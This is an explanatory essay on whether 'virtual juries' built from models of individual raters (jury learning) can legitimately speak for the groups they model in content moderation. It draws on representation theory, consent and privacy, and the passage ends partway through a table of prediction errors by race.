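# Legitimacy of virtual juries: whether modeled group judgments are ones those groups endorse

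## How a virtual jury reaches a verdict, and what endorsement would mean

A virtual jury is built from statistical models, each of which predicts how one real person would judge an item such as an online comment. Software selects some of these models by a rule about which kinds of people should sit on the jury, then combines their predictions into one decision. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method and tried it on content moderation, which means deciding what a platform should do with posts that may harm its users. A platform can ask how a panel of six women and six men would rate a comment and get an answer at once, without convening the panel. The twelve people behind the models take no part in the decision. Whether the decision still carries any authority from the groups it models is a separate question from how well the software works, and harder to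 answer.

### Why one label is not enough

Most toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labeled. A developer pays several raters to score each comment, merges the scores into a single label by majority vote or averaging, and trains the classifier to reproduce that label. This has worked well for tasks on which careful people agree, such as naming the object in a photograph, but people often disagree about toxicity. In the data that Gordon and colleagues used, raters scored comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the researchers counted any score of 1 (slightly toxic) or more as toxic, pairs of raters disagreed 35.9 percent of the time on whether a comment was toxic.

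The data behind that figure come from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), which oversampled comments from the range in which pilot raters had split, so the figure does not describe ordinary online traffic. But platforms most need a defensible rule for contested comments, and raters disagree about more than toxicity. In a misinformation task that Gordon and colleagues cite, three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web links.

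A majority label doesn't record who dissented. If three of five raters find a remark about Black women harmless and two find it toxic, the stored label is "not toxic", even if the two dissenters are the only Black women among the five. A classifier that learns from thousands of such labels will consistently reproduce the majority's view. Gordon (2023), in *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, calls the product of merging raters' judgments this way an "aggregate pseudo-human". Majority labels may also be inconsistent with one another. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) shows how majority voting can mark one sentence as hate speech and leave another with similar content unmarked.

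Some developers instead train a model to predict the spread of opinion, for instance that 40 percent of raters will call a comment toxic. This percentage shows how large the minority is but not who belongs to it, so a moderator can't use it to give more weight to the people a comment targets.

### From ratings to a verdict

Jury learning keeps the individual ratings and models the people who gave them. Kumar and colleagues recruited 17,280 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each $1 for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. Five raters scored each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. In a pilot with ten raters per comment, five ratings were enough to bring 78 percent of comments close to the ten-rater average. Each rater scored at least 20 comments, and few scored more. The survey also asked about gender,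 race, age, education, politics, religion and parenthood, and raters could decline to answer.

From this the system has to predict how any of these people would score a comment that none of them has seen. Gordon and colleagues treat the task much as a film service treats the question of which films a subscriber will like, with the added difficulty that every film is new. Their model works with three kinds of embedding, an embedding being a list of numbers that the software adjusts during training until similar things have similar lists:

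- The content embedding represents the comment. It comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, which Gordon and colleagues first adapted to toxicity with a separate dataset.
- The group embeddings represent the categories to which a rater belongs, such as "conservative" or "female". They pool the ratings of everyone in the category, which helps when a single rater has left few ratings.
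- The rater embedding represents the one person and captures how that person departs from others in the same groups.

A recommender network joins the three lists and returns a single number, the predicted rating. Training adjusts the lists and the network together to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. With only the group embeddings, the model would always make the same prediction for two liberal Black women of the same age, education and family situation; the rater embedding allows their predictions to differ. But 20 ratings reveal little about a person, so the model must also rely on ratings from other people who seem similar. Gordon and colleagues warn that a model can rely on these too much and erase an unusual view. Their predictions differed from the raters' actual scores by 0.61 points on average.

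Next, a practitioner (whoever builds or runs the classifier) sets the jury composition, which specifies how many seats go to raters with particular characteristics. A jury has twelve seats by default. One seat might go to any rater who identifies as Black, and another to a Black LGBTQ+ woman. The software picks raters at random from those who fit and rejects a composition if the dataset has too few of them. The composition can also depend on the comment. In one piece of sample code, six of the twelve seats go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black raters if it contains "#blm".

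A single draw of twelve jurors could be unrepresentative, so the software repeats the draw. In their evaluation, Gordon and colleagues drew 100 juries for each composition, averaged the twelve predicted ratings within each jury, and took the median of the 100 averages, a method called the median of means. The comment counts as toxic if the median is 1 or more.

Suppose three juries give mean ratings of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.2. The median is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so the modeled verdict is "toxic". But the first jury, which has the same composition as the others but different people, would have let the comment pass. The interface displays the share of sampled juries that agree with the verdict, so a practitioner can see whether it is 51 or 99 percent.

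The median protects against a few bad predictions, but not against an error that affects nearly every juror. If large errors raised the third jury's mean from 1.2 to 3.0, the median would still be 1.1. But suppose a piece of slang leads the model to score the comment 0.2 too low for every juror. The means become 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, the median falls to 0.9, and the verdict changes to "not toxic". Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator handles errors about a small number of jurors better than systematic errors.

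The verdict also depends on the rule for combining ratings and the threshold for calling a comment toxic, and the jurors choose neither. Suppose eight jurors have a predicted rating of 0 and four have a predicted rating of 3.3. The mean is 1.1, so the comment is judged toxic, although two-thirds of the jury are predicted to find nothing wrong with it. A majority vote would have found it not toxic. Gordon and colleagues use majority vote for tasks with categories and the mean for tasks with a scale, such as this one. Kumar and colleagues, working with the same rating data, called a comment toxic only if it was rated at least "moderately toxic", which is 2 on the scale, so a jury mean of 1.1 would fall below their threshold.

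The verdict also depends on the jury's composition, and changing a single seat can reverse it. Suppose a comment has a predicted score of 0.8 for one group and 1.3 for a stricter one. With eight seats for the more tolerant group and four for the stricter one, the mean is (8 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.3) / 12 = 0.97, and the verdict is "not toxic". Giving one more seat to the stricter group raises the mean to (7 × 0.8 + 5 × 1.3) / 12 = 1.01, which reverses the verdict. The system can automatically search for the allocation of seats closest to the current one that reverses the outcome, and it shows the practitioner this "counterfactual jury". Composition matters a good deal in practice, since juries that moderators designed reversed 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions on average.

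### Where the method comes from

The idea of letting models vote is older than the jury metaphor. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They proposed learning a model of each voter, then merging the models into a single summary that would be used to make decisions. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, dropped the merging step. Working with a nonprofit that distributes donated food, they kept a separate model for each participating donor, recipient organization, volunteer and employee, and had all the models rank the possible destinations of every donation. They called this virtual democracy. In 2021, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran applied a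 related idea to text labeling, training networks on each rater's own labels, and matched or beat the usual models on seven tasks. Gordon and colleagues added an explicit choice of who sits on the jury. Some later work models groups instead of individuals. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses votes from models of countries, because the 13 comparisons available per Moral Machine visitor are too few for an accurate personal model. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how well they agree, and reports better results than either majority labels or individual models, with fewer resources. The gain in accuracy may be real, but a cluster's prediction doesn't represent any particular person who could look at it and disown it.

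In persona prompting, a user asks a language model to answer as, say, a 40-year-old conservative woman. Unlike all of these, it uses no recorded judgments from the person it is supposed to represent.

### Four claims in one word

Gordon and colleagues borrow two features of the American jury: a group votes in place of a single decision-maker, and some process selects the group. They say plainly that they do not borrow deliberation, so modeled jurors never hear one another's reasons. Even so, the word carries a good deal with it. A platform that announces "a jury of twelve found this comment toxic" may lead its users to believe any or all of the following:

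- The models correctly predict what these twelve raters would say.
- The raters resemble the groups whose seats they fill.
- Those groups would endorse the verdict.
- The verdict has authority over those groups, or authority to speak for them.

Each claim can fail while the ones above it hold, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to test, since a researcher can hold back some ratings and compare them with the predictions. There is also a theoretical reason to hope that a verdict will be more reliable than the predictions that go into it. Kahng and colleagues studied the Borda count, a voting rule under which each voter's ranking of *m* options gives *m* − 1 points to the top option, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. They proved that if two options' true average scores are far enough apart, the chance that predicted rankings put them in the wrong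 order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The choice of rule matters, because for a large family of rules that rely on head-to-head majorities, they constructed elections with wide margins in which prediction errors are still likely to flip the result.

The proof assumes that each voter's predicted ranking varies randomly around their true ranking, independently of the other voters. This assumption may be reasonable when each voter has supplied about 100 comparisons, as in the food project, and the models predict roughly nine in ten pairs correctly. It is doubtful for jury learning, where all jurors share one reading of the comment and many share group embeddings. If that reading is wrong, it is likely to be wrong for every juror, as in the slang example above.

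Held-back data from the same raters cannot show whether those raters resemble the wider groups they stand for. A seat marked "non-binary" goes to one of the roughly 170 people, 1 percent of Kumar and colleagues' raters, who chose that category. All the raters did paid tasks on Mechanical Turk and lived in the United States, and only 3 percent were 65 or older. Jury composition can give small groups more seats, but it cannot add people to the pool, and narrow combinations of traits have few raters. The test set that Gordon and colleagues used, for example, included 54 conservative Hispanic men. Drawing 100 juries averages over the differences among the non-binary raters in the dataset, but it does not show how those raters differ from other non-binary people.

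Group membership predicts toxicity ratings, but rather weakly. In Kumar and colleagues' regression, identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds that a rater would call a random comment toxic by 1.64, with other traits held constant. The same researchers adjusted an existing classifier's cutoff to match which comments people wanted to see. Compared with a single cutoff for everyone, setting one for each person raised average accuracy by 86 percent, while setting one for each demographic group raised it by at most 20.6 percent. Inferring an individual's opinion from their group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. Gordon and colleagues model individuals partly to avoid it, but they admit that it can return at the last step, when the software reduces 100 juries to one verdict. A headline such as "women find this toxic" then includes many women who don't find it toxic.

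### Endorsement and authority

Suppose now that the predictions are right and the raters are typical. It would still be open whether anyone accepts the result.

Acceptance comes in two forms. Individual endorsement means that a person sees a judgment that a model has predicted for them, or that someone has attributed to their group, and accepts it. A forecast that they would accept it does not count, because it is only another prediction. Collective endorsement means that a group accepts a judgment as its own through a procedure its members recognize, such as a membership vote or a decision by delegates they chose. Neither form guarantees the other. Most members may privately agree with a verdict the group has never considered, and a group may properly adopt a position that many of its members dislike.

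A verdict can be accurate without winning endorsement. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, raters scored how toxic they personally found each comment and separately said whether it should be allowed online. Thirty percent of the raters would never have removed a comment, yet about a tenth of these, some 500 people, had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". If a model correctly predicts a 4 for one of them, a platform that deletes the comment because of that prediction does what the rater said should not happen. Jury learning trains on the toxicity scores, so it doesn't take the rater's opinion about removal into account.

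Training on the other question would close this particular gap, and a platform that means to delete comments probably should do it. But the raters would still be answering a survey about comments in general, for which they had accepted a dollar, rather than ruling on a case. Kumar and colleagues also did not present a modeled verdict to anyone, so their figures show that judgment and endorsement can differ but do not measure how often they do.

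Authority is a further step, and perceived legitimacy is different from representative authority. Perceived legitimacy is people's reported belief that a decision process is fair and deserves deference. Gordon and colleagues, who included it in their surveys, describe it as "willingness to grant deference and authority". Representative authority is a standing to speak or decide for others that those others have reason to recognize, whatever they say in surveys. A well-designed survey can measure perceived legitimacy but cannot by itself establish representative authority, because people may defer to a process they misunderstand or distrust one they have good reason to accept. Authority also does not require agreement in each case; a court's verdict, for example, binds a defendant who thinks it mistaken.

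A group can endorse a verdict that lacks authority. In the scenario Gordon and colleagues use to explain their system, Saanvi, the founder of a news-sharing network, finds that she and her members often disagree with her toxicity classifier. She puts together a jury that she believes reflects the community and tests it privately, and the decisions begin to make more sense to her and the members. Suppose they went further and agreed with every decision. Saanvi would still have picked the jury alone, from raters who may never have visited her site, and she could replace it without asking anyone. The members would like the results, but they would not have given her or the jury a mandate.

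In the next part of the scenario, Saanvi invites members to try out different jury compositions and settle on one together. The members have now taken part in the procedure and have a rule they can hold her to. This may give the jury some authority over the network's own users, whether or not its predictions improve. The members reserve four seats for women when an article concerns women's rights, but the jury still has no standing to speak for women in general, because women outside the network had no say in the arrangement.

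The two older voting systems differ in the same way. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the car's choice as the one that "society" finds least catastrophic, and add in parentheses that the voters who supplied the data represent society. Those voters were whoever came to a website, and pedestrians in the path of a car would have little reason to see them as their representatives. In the food project, the voters are the service's donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, and they decided how much weight each group would carry. Both systems use models to forecast what people would choose, but a food pantry that loses a donation under the second can at least trace the rule back to a decision that people in its position helped make.

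## Arguments about representation and consent

Political theorists have long disagreed about what gives one person standing to act for others. They write mostly about legislators, who, unlike modeled jurors, can argue, change their minds and lose elections. But the conditions they propose are general enough to apply to a modeled verdict, and a virtual jury meets some of them better than one might expect.

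### Authorization, accountability and acting for others

Much of the modern debate starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representation as making present again something that is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the views of representation that Pitkin found in ordinary usage. They variously stress how a representative gained the position (authorization), whether constituents can hold the representative to account (accountability), how closely the representative resembles them (descriptive representation), what the representative means to them (symbolic representation) and whether the representative acts in their interest (substantive representation).

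A virtual jury can have some authorization, as when the members of Saanvi's network agree on its composition. But they approve only a rule for filling seats and do not choose the raters who fill them.

Accountability is harder to supply. The people a modeled juror stands for cannot remove it the way constituents can vote out a legislator whose actions they dislike. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge doubts that accountability should rest on punishment alone, partly because sanctions often fail. In her "selection model", constituents choose someone who already wants what they want, so they have less need to monitor that person. Jury learning seems to fit this model, because a platform that wants the views of Black women can select jurors modeled on Black women from the start. But in Mansbridge's model, constituents choose their own representative, who still owes them an explanation.

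Modeled jurors can't give reasons for their ratings. Kumar and colleagues let raters who found a comment toxic tick reasons, such as that it was threatening, insulting or an attack on someone's identity, but the model that Gordon and colleagues built predicts only the rating. A practitioner can look up how a juror rated similar comments in the past, which may make the prediction easier to understand, but can't ask the juror a follow-up question.

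Pitkin cared most about the condition that a representative act for others. A representative must promote the interests of people who can themselves act and judge, and must do so in a way that the represented person "does not object to what is done in his name". The representative need not follow every wish, but those wishes must be able to influence what the representative does. A virtual jury has no built-in way for a group's wishes to influence its modeled members. Kumar and colleagues collected their comments between December 2019 and August 2020, and if a group's views have changed since then, its modeled members will keep voting as before until someone gathers new ratings.

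The raters also spoke for themselves, since the survey asked how toxic they "personally" found each comment. In theorists' terms, they were neither delegates, who carry out their constituents' wishes, nor trustees, who use their own judgment about what is best. A practitioner later turned their answers into votes on behalf of a group.

### When resemblance matters

Descriptive representation seems to be the strongest argument for virtual juries, because each seat goes to a real member of the group. Mansbridge gives a qualified defense of it in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). She points out that descriptive representatives may share experiences as well as visible traits with their constituents. For example, a legislator who grew up on a farm represents farmers descriptively.

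Under this definition, a jury can match a group's demographics without including people who have the relevant experience. In Kumar and colleagues' regression, being a woman rather than a man multiplied the odds of rating a random comment as toxic by 0.95, belonging to a racial minority by 1.13, and having personally been the target of similar comments by 1.48, with other factors held constant. Gordon and colleagues do not list experience of harassment among their rater characteristics, though a practitioner could add it because the survey asked about it. Without it, a seat for a woman may go to someone who has never received the kind of message that the jury is judging.

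How people come to serve also affects whom they resemble. Mansbridge describes research on New Hampshire, which in the 1970s had the highest percentage of women legislators of any state. The job paid $200 a year and attracted little competition, so it drew many older homemakers, most of whom did not see themselves as acting for women. A survey that pays $1 on Mechanical Turk will also draw people in particular circumstances, though probably different ones.

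A virtual jury offers little in the four situations where Mansbridge thinks descriptive representation is most valuable: when a group distrusts the people who would otherwise represent it, when its interests are still "uncrystallized" (its members have not fully articulated them), when a history of subordination has made people doubt that its members can rule, and when past discrimination has weakened its attachment to the political system.

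Where there is distrust, a representative's shared background helps because it makes communication easier. *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) cites evidence that Black Americans are more likely to contact Black representatives, and that Black representatives are more likely to answer Black citizens who ask for help, even those from other districts. Modeled jurors don't offer this kind of communication because nobody can contact them.

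When interests are uncrystallized, legislators can draw on their own experience to raise a concern before it reaches a campaign platform. Mansbridge credits the growing presence of women and Black politicians with turning childcare, sexual harassment and Black maternal health into campaign issues. A rater-level model relies on reactions to past comments. If people invent a new way to humiliate women, the model can compare it with older insults, but it can't detect a harm that the recorded ratings don't reflect.

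The other two benefits depend on people visibly holding power. A woman in a legislature shows that women can govern, but using a woman's old survey answers to make a prediction does not, because it gives her no power. Surveys would be needed to show whether a modeled jury makes a group feel more attached to a platform. Even real representatives may have less of this effect than one would hope. Mansbridge accepts the political scientist Katherine Tate's point that Black constituents feel better represented by Black politicians but do not come to trust the wider system more.

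Mansbridge also separates deliberation from aggregation, in which representatives count votes to settle a conflict of interests. She thinks deliberation needs descriptive representation far more than aggregation does. A right-handed legislator who would lose the next election by ignoring left-handers has reason enough to vote for their interests. Modeled jurors only vote, but they face no election, so only their resemblance to the group connects their votes with it.

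Mansbridge holds that when votes are aggregated, groups with conflicting interests should have votes in proportion to their numbers. This supports some correction of ordinary training data. Gordon and colleagues averaged the makeup of the raters behind each comment and found an "implicit jury" that was 74 percent White. Mansbridge puts the share of Americans who identified as white in the 2020 census at 64 percent. On a jury of twelve, these figures correspond to about nine and eight White jurors, though the two sources may define the category differently. Proportionality therefore justifies reassigning about one seat. A practitioner who gives a targeted group several times its share needs another argument, such as that its members know more about the harm or have more at stake.

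Mansbridge suggests deciding which groups have a claim to reserved seats by asking whether existing arrangements give a group fewer seats than chance would, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have ever deliberately kept them from doing so. Demographic data can help answer the first question and history can help answer the last, but answering the second requires asking the group's members.

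A virtual jury represents differences within a group well. Mansbridge says that a Congress with two Black members who disagree, such as William Gray and George Crockett in the 1980s, represents Black Americans better than a Congress with only one of them. The software draws 100 juries, so it includes far more of a group's internal disagreement than a single token member could. The interface also shows where each juror falls within the group. This partly answers the charge of essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share one nature.

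Still, Mansbridge warns that resemblance can lull people into thinking someone is looking after their interests. A platform that advertises six women on its jury encourages the same mistake, and its users have fewer ways than voters to discover it.

### A claim that others can reject

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that Pitkin treats the represented group as if its interests were already known. In his view, would-be representatives also portray the group, and they always do so selectively. Representation is therefore a claim that people make and others may dispute. Saward divides such a claim into five parts, each of which has a counterpart in a virtual jury:

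- The maker is the practitioner or platform that builds the jury and announces its verdict.
- The subject is the panel of modeled jurors that the maker puts forward.
- The object is the picture of the group that the panel stands for, such as "women, who find this comment toxic".
- The referent is the actual population of women, with all their disagreements.
- The audience is whoever receives the claim, which may be a moderator, the user who wrote the comment, or women themselves.

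Saward's list makes it easier to see that the platform, not the modeled women, is making a claim about women and using the jury as evidence.

For Saward, the audience can always dispute such a claim by asking, in effect, "who are you to tell me what I want?" A virtual jury can allow for this if the platform is open about using one. Gordon and colleagues propose that organizations publish their jury compositions and let anyone experiment with the interface. They compare the resulting arguments to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American trial objects that the other side has removed a juror on impermissible grounds. But if a platform deletes a comment without explanation, women cannot object, because they do not know that anyone has claimed to speak for them.

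Claims to represent a group can also silence its members. Saward warns that such claims may become weapons for elites with privileged access to the technology of making them. If a women's organization complains about a moderation rule, the platform could reply that a virtual jury of women has already approved it. The organization could object that it was never consulted, but the platform could still cite the jury's approval figure.

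Whose acceptance counts also matters. Saward argues in *Making Representations* that a claim to represent a group gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions, and that political theorists should not decide the matter for that constituency. Wilker notes in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation* that the audience judging the claim could be the group itself, the whole constituency or the decision-makers. A platform's moderators may accept a modeled jury as representing women and act on its judgments before any woman has heard of it. Their acceptance would give the jury influence, but it can't be women's collective endorsement.

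According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2024) argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative of a group simply by treating that person's statements as the group's. The person need not want the role or even know about it, and Salkin holds that the audience's treatment does not amount to authorization. Jury learning can put raters in this position through statements they never made, because the software predicts what they would say.

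Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, distinguishes acting for people, as an elected politician does for voters, from portraying them as being a certain way, as a picture does. A model that correctly predicts that most women in the data would call a comment toxic portrays those women accurately. The right to act for them depends on a relationship that accurate prediction does not create.

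### What the raters agreed to

Kumar and colleagues advertised their task on Mechanical Turk as an invitation to "Participate in a survey about content online". Workers first confirmed that they understood the consent form, were at least 18 and were willing to take part in "this study". The researchers then asked them to help review some comments and showed them 20. The researchers' institutional review board, which checks the ethics of studies on people, had approved the work. The published survey includes the statement workers agreed to but not the consent form, which may have said more about later uses of the answers. The published text does not mention models of individual raters or decisions about other people's posts.

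One can argue that the raters' agreement was enough, because a rater-level model is just another use of answers they have already sold. They knew that researchers would use their answers, and Kumar and colleagues released the data partly so that others could build new classifiers. Any classifier trained on labels relies on them for as long as it runs, and hardly anyone thinks that the people who supplied the labels should approve each of its decisions.

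Unlike a conventional classifier, a rater-level model produces answers for a rater that the rater never gave. A conventional classifier mixes one person's 20 scores with more than half a million others, and nobody takes its output for that person's opinion. Jury learning, by contrast, displays each predicted score as a particular juror's vote, beside the juror's gender, race and politics. Someone who agrees to answer 20 questions has not obviously agreed to let others answer more questions on their behalf.

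Suppose a platform reserves one of twelve jury seats for a non-binary rater and draws 100 juries for every comment. About 170 raters qualify, so over a million comments each would fill the seat almost 600,000 times on average. All of those votes would rest on the 20 or so ratings the person once gave for a dollar.

The wording that Kumar and colleagues published doesn't cover this, understandably, since they were studying disagreement and jury learning appeared the following year. New projects could ask for the right permission by telling raters that software will predict their judgments on comments they have not seen, saying who will use the predictions and for how long, and letting raters withdraw. According to Gordon and colleagues, participants in the food-donation project even designed the models of their own beliefs.

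### The privacy cost of a seat

Before a jury can include a Black LGBTQ+ woman, someone must record that a particular rater is Black, LGBTQ+ and a woman. Kumar and colleagues asked raters about traits including sexual orientation and transgender identity. Raters could protect themselves by declining to answer, but a rater who doesn't disclose a trait can't fill a seat that requires it. The seats for a stigmatized group will therefore go to members willing to disclose their membership to a stranger for a dollar, who may not be typical of the group.

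Removing names gives limited protection, especially to people in small groups. Of the roughly 170 non-binary raters, about five would be 65 or older if age and gender identity were unrelated in the data. If about 71 percent of those five were White and not Hispanic, like the raters as a whole, only one or two would be Hispanic or not White. An acquaintance who knew that such a person had taken the survey could probably find that person's row in the dataset and learn their religion, politics and opinions on 20 comments.

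Gordon and colleagues acknowledge the danger of data recovery and record linkage attacks, in which someone extracts private information or matches it with another source. They recommend warning future raters that others may be able to recover their traits. They also suggest differential privacy, a family of methods that add calibrated random noise so that no result depends much on any one person. Jury learning models individuals in order to preserve unusual views, but noise that hides an unusual rater's influence also makes it harder to learn what is unusual about that rater's views.

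Privacy also conflicts with openness. In the interface that Gordon and colleagues designed, a practitioner can open any juror's record and see all their ratings and background information, which helps show that the jurors are real people with views of their own. But Gordon and colleagues also want organizations to make the interface public, so that outsiders can test how different juries decide. Publishing every record would expose the raters, but outsiders would have less to check if the records were removed. Full anonymity would also prevent a platform from contacting raters to ask whether they accept the predictions.

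The software may also reveal things that raters chose not to disclose. Someone might skip the question about religion and still have a profile that predicts strong reactions to jokes about a particular faith. More accurate models can reveal more of this undisclosed information.

### Would the group have agreed?

Even if every rater gave informed consent, the groups they belong to would not have consented. A woman can agree to let software predict her own judgments, but she can't agree on behalf of other women, who did not appoint her.

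Even if a platform could show that women would accept the arrangement once someone explained it to them, it would not have their consent. In a well-known objection to arguments of this kind, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract. If a neighbor takes a man's car without asking, he can't defend himself by saying that the man would gladly have lent it. Consent changes what other people may do because someone gives it, so correctly predicting that someone would have given it doesn't have the same effect.

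A hypothetical agreement can still point to good reasons for using a jury. If women would accept a jury because it protects them from abuse and places little burden on others, the platform should defend the jury on those grounds. Claiming that women have in some sense agreed to it does not strengthen that defense.

David Estlund's theory of normative consent is the strongest reply to this objection. Estlund, a political philosopher, argues that refusing consent normally keeps a person free of someone else's authority, but may not do so when refusing would be wrong. Suppose that, after a plane crash, a trained crew member starts telling the uninjured passengers how to help the others. A passenger who says "I never agreed to take orders from you" may still be under the crew member's authority, because a decent person would have agreed. Even a passenger who would certainly have refused is bound,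 since refusing would have been wrong, so the argument doesn't depend on predicting what the passenger would have said.

This avoids Dworkin's objection, and it may help a platform with its own users. A forum needs some rule about abuse, and people who want to post there arguably should accept a reasonable one. But several rules may be reasonable, and one forum might use a virtual jury while another relies on elected moderators. A user who rejects the jury but would accept the moderators has not refused to do their fair share, so the argument supports having some moderation system but not specifically a jury. The crash is different because there is no time to choose among alternatives.

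The argument is harder still to extend to the groups. For normative consent to apply, it would have to be wrong for women to refuse to let a platform present predictions as their judgment. It is hard to see why it would be, since the platform could ask some women directly, or use the same predictions and announce only that "our system flagged this comment". Their refusal would still leave the platform free to moderate. Estlund's argument is also about authority to give orders, which someone may have without being entitled to speak for anyone, like the crew member in the example, who directs the passengers but does not represent them.

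### Predicting what a patient would choose

Medical ethicists have debated a similar problem in more detail. When an unconscious patient has left no instructions, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, and relatives may guess wrong. A patient preference predictor would estimate the answer statistically from the choices of people who resemble the patient. Ethicists debate whether following an accurate prediction respects the patient's autonomy.

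The argument in favor is that if the aim is to give patients the treatment they would have chosen, the most accurate method serves that aim best. A daughter who can't bear to lose her father may guess wrong, and her guess doesn't protect his autonomy just because she is family.

Critics may answer that autonomy includes making one's own decisions for one's own reasons. Suppose a predictor recommends against surgery for a man of 80 because most men of his age with similar education refuse it. He might well have refused too, but because he wanted to attend a wedding the following week. The prediction would match his choice but not reflect his reasons. He might even have objected to a decision based on his age, or have preferred to let his daughter decide, whatever she chose. A predictor that drew on his own past decisions would come closer to his reasons, much as the rater embedding brings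 jury learning closer to an individual than group averages can, but he still would not have made the decision himself.

A patient can settle part of this dispute in advance by telling doctors, in a signed document, to use the predictor. Doctors who follow the prediction would then be carrying out a decision the patient actually made. Raters could also authorize predictions about themselves, which is another reason to ask for their explicit permission.

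The comparison is less favorable to virtual juries in other respects. Doctors turn to prediction because the patient can't answer and someone must decide, whereas most raters and members of their groups can answer. Asking everyone about every comment would be impractical, but a platform could ask some of them about some comments. The decisions also differ in whom they affect. A patient's predicted preference governs his own treatment, so an accurate prediction may give him what he wanted. A rater's predicted judgment helps to remove a stranger's post, and the stranger has no reason to accept the jury's authority just because the prediction is accurate.

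### The hidden majority

Defenders of jury learning can reply that most of these objections apply equally to the systems already in use. Every toxicity classifier adopts somebody's judgments. Merged labels carry the majority's view, and Gordon and colleagues add that training rewards a model for predicting the largest group correctly even if developers keep every label. Nobody authorized that majority or can hold it to account, and few people know who belongs to it. If a platform must use a classifier anyway and doesn't choose a jury, it gets the one already in the data, which is 74 percent White.

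Existing systems also often disagreed with Kumar and colleagues' raters. The raters agreed with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, on only half of the comments it scored as at least 90 percent likely to be toxic. A tool that Instagram used to discourage hurtful posts flagged 27 percent of the comments that most raters found toxic. These 2021 figures overstate the everyday error rate because they come from the same sample, which was deliberately chosen to include contested comments.

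An explicit jury at least lets people see the choice of jurors and argue about it. Gordon and colleagues give the example of an activist who wonders whether a platform removed her posts because the raters behind its classifier had different politics from hers. With a conventional classifier, she can't find out. If the platform publishes its jury composition, she can see whose judgments it relied on and demand a change.

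Gordon and colleagues call jury learning "a form of procedural justice", meaning that they defend how it reaches decisions without promising that the decisions will be fair. They add that a practitioner who seats racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that the method is unlikely to change who holds power over a platform. Even with these limits, a platform has good reason to prefer an explicit jury to a hidden majority. Hiding the majority doesn't make the older majority-label classifier more legitimate, and a critic who rejects the jury for lack of consent should reject that classifier too.

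Even if a jury is more open than a conventional classifier, that doesn't give it the authority to speak for anyone. Its verdict also implies something about a group's views, which a conventional classifier's score usually does not. A platform that reports a toxicity score of 0.9 claims that a comment is probably toxic, but one that reports the verdict of a jury with six Black members suggests something about what Black people think, and so has to show that it may speak for them.

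Some moderation decisions need no representative. A platform can let users decide for themselves which comments they want to see by giving each of them a personal filter. A jury is needed only when the platform must make one decision for everyone, such as whether to delete a comment.

Talk of including people's voices has also drawn criticism in a neighboring field. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) examines what using generative AI in place of human participants means for representation and inclusion. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) describes a company that advertises user research "without the users", and concludes that language models can complement but not replace human participants.

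These works are about language models that imitate participants, often through persona prompting. Jury learning is less exposed to the criticism because it starts from judgments that real people gave, but the concern about participation still applies. When a platform uses a woman's ratings in a decision, she can't ask what the verdict is for, question the options or refuse to take part in the case. If the platform then counts her among the people it has consulted, calling her "included" is misleading, however accurate the model is.

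The idea that models should complement people also suggests a more modest use for a virtual jury. In Gordon and colleagues' scenario, Saanvi's network ends up using its jury to decide which comments human moderators should look at first. This requires much less authority than deleting comments, because a person still makes the decision and can explain it. It also makes it harder for the platform to avoid blame by pointing to its jury, which Gordon and colleagues worry companies may do. They insist that whoever deploys a classifier remains responsible for what it does. Some raters would surely agree. The survey asked them to rank who was most responsible for dealing with toxic comments, and one option was the website hosting the comments. A rater who put the website first may unknowingly be supplying the votes that the website cites to justify its decisions.

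The case against the hidden majority also depends on how well the models predict minority raters. Gordon and colleagues train their network to reduce the average error over all ratings, most of which came from White raters. A model can do well on average while predicting a small group badly. The jury would then include the intended mix of people, but their predicted votes could lean towards the majority's views. Gordon and colleagues recognize this risk and recommend reporting accuracy separately for each group.

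## Tests of whether the models predict their raters

Researchers can check how well a model predicts minority raters by holding back some of their ratings. Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on 5,000 comments that none of the raters in the training data had seen, and compared its predictions with 24,545 scores raters had given them. They measured the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual scores. If a rater gives a comment a 3 and the model predicts 2.4, the error is 0.6 points.

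### Errors for individual raters

The jury learning model had an MAE of 0.61 on the 0-to-4 scale. A standard classifier, which predicts the same score for every rater, had an MAE of 0.90. Gordon and colleagues also trained their model without the rater embedding, so it could use only the comment and the rater's groups, and this version had an MAE of 0.81. Most of the improvement over the standard classifier therefore came from information about individuals.

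An overall average can hide poor predictions for small groups, so the researchers also calculated the MAE by race and gender:

| Raters | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
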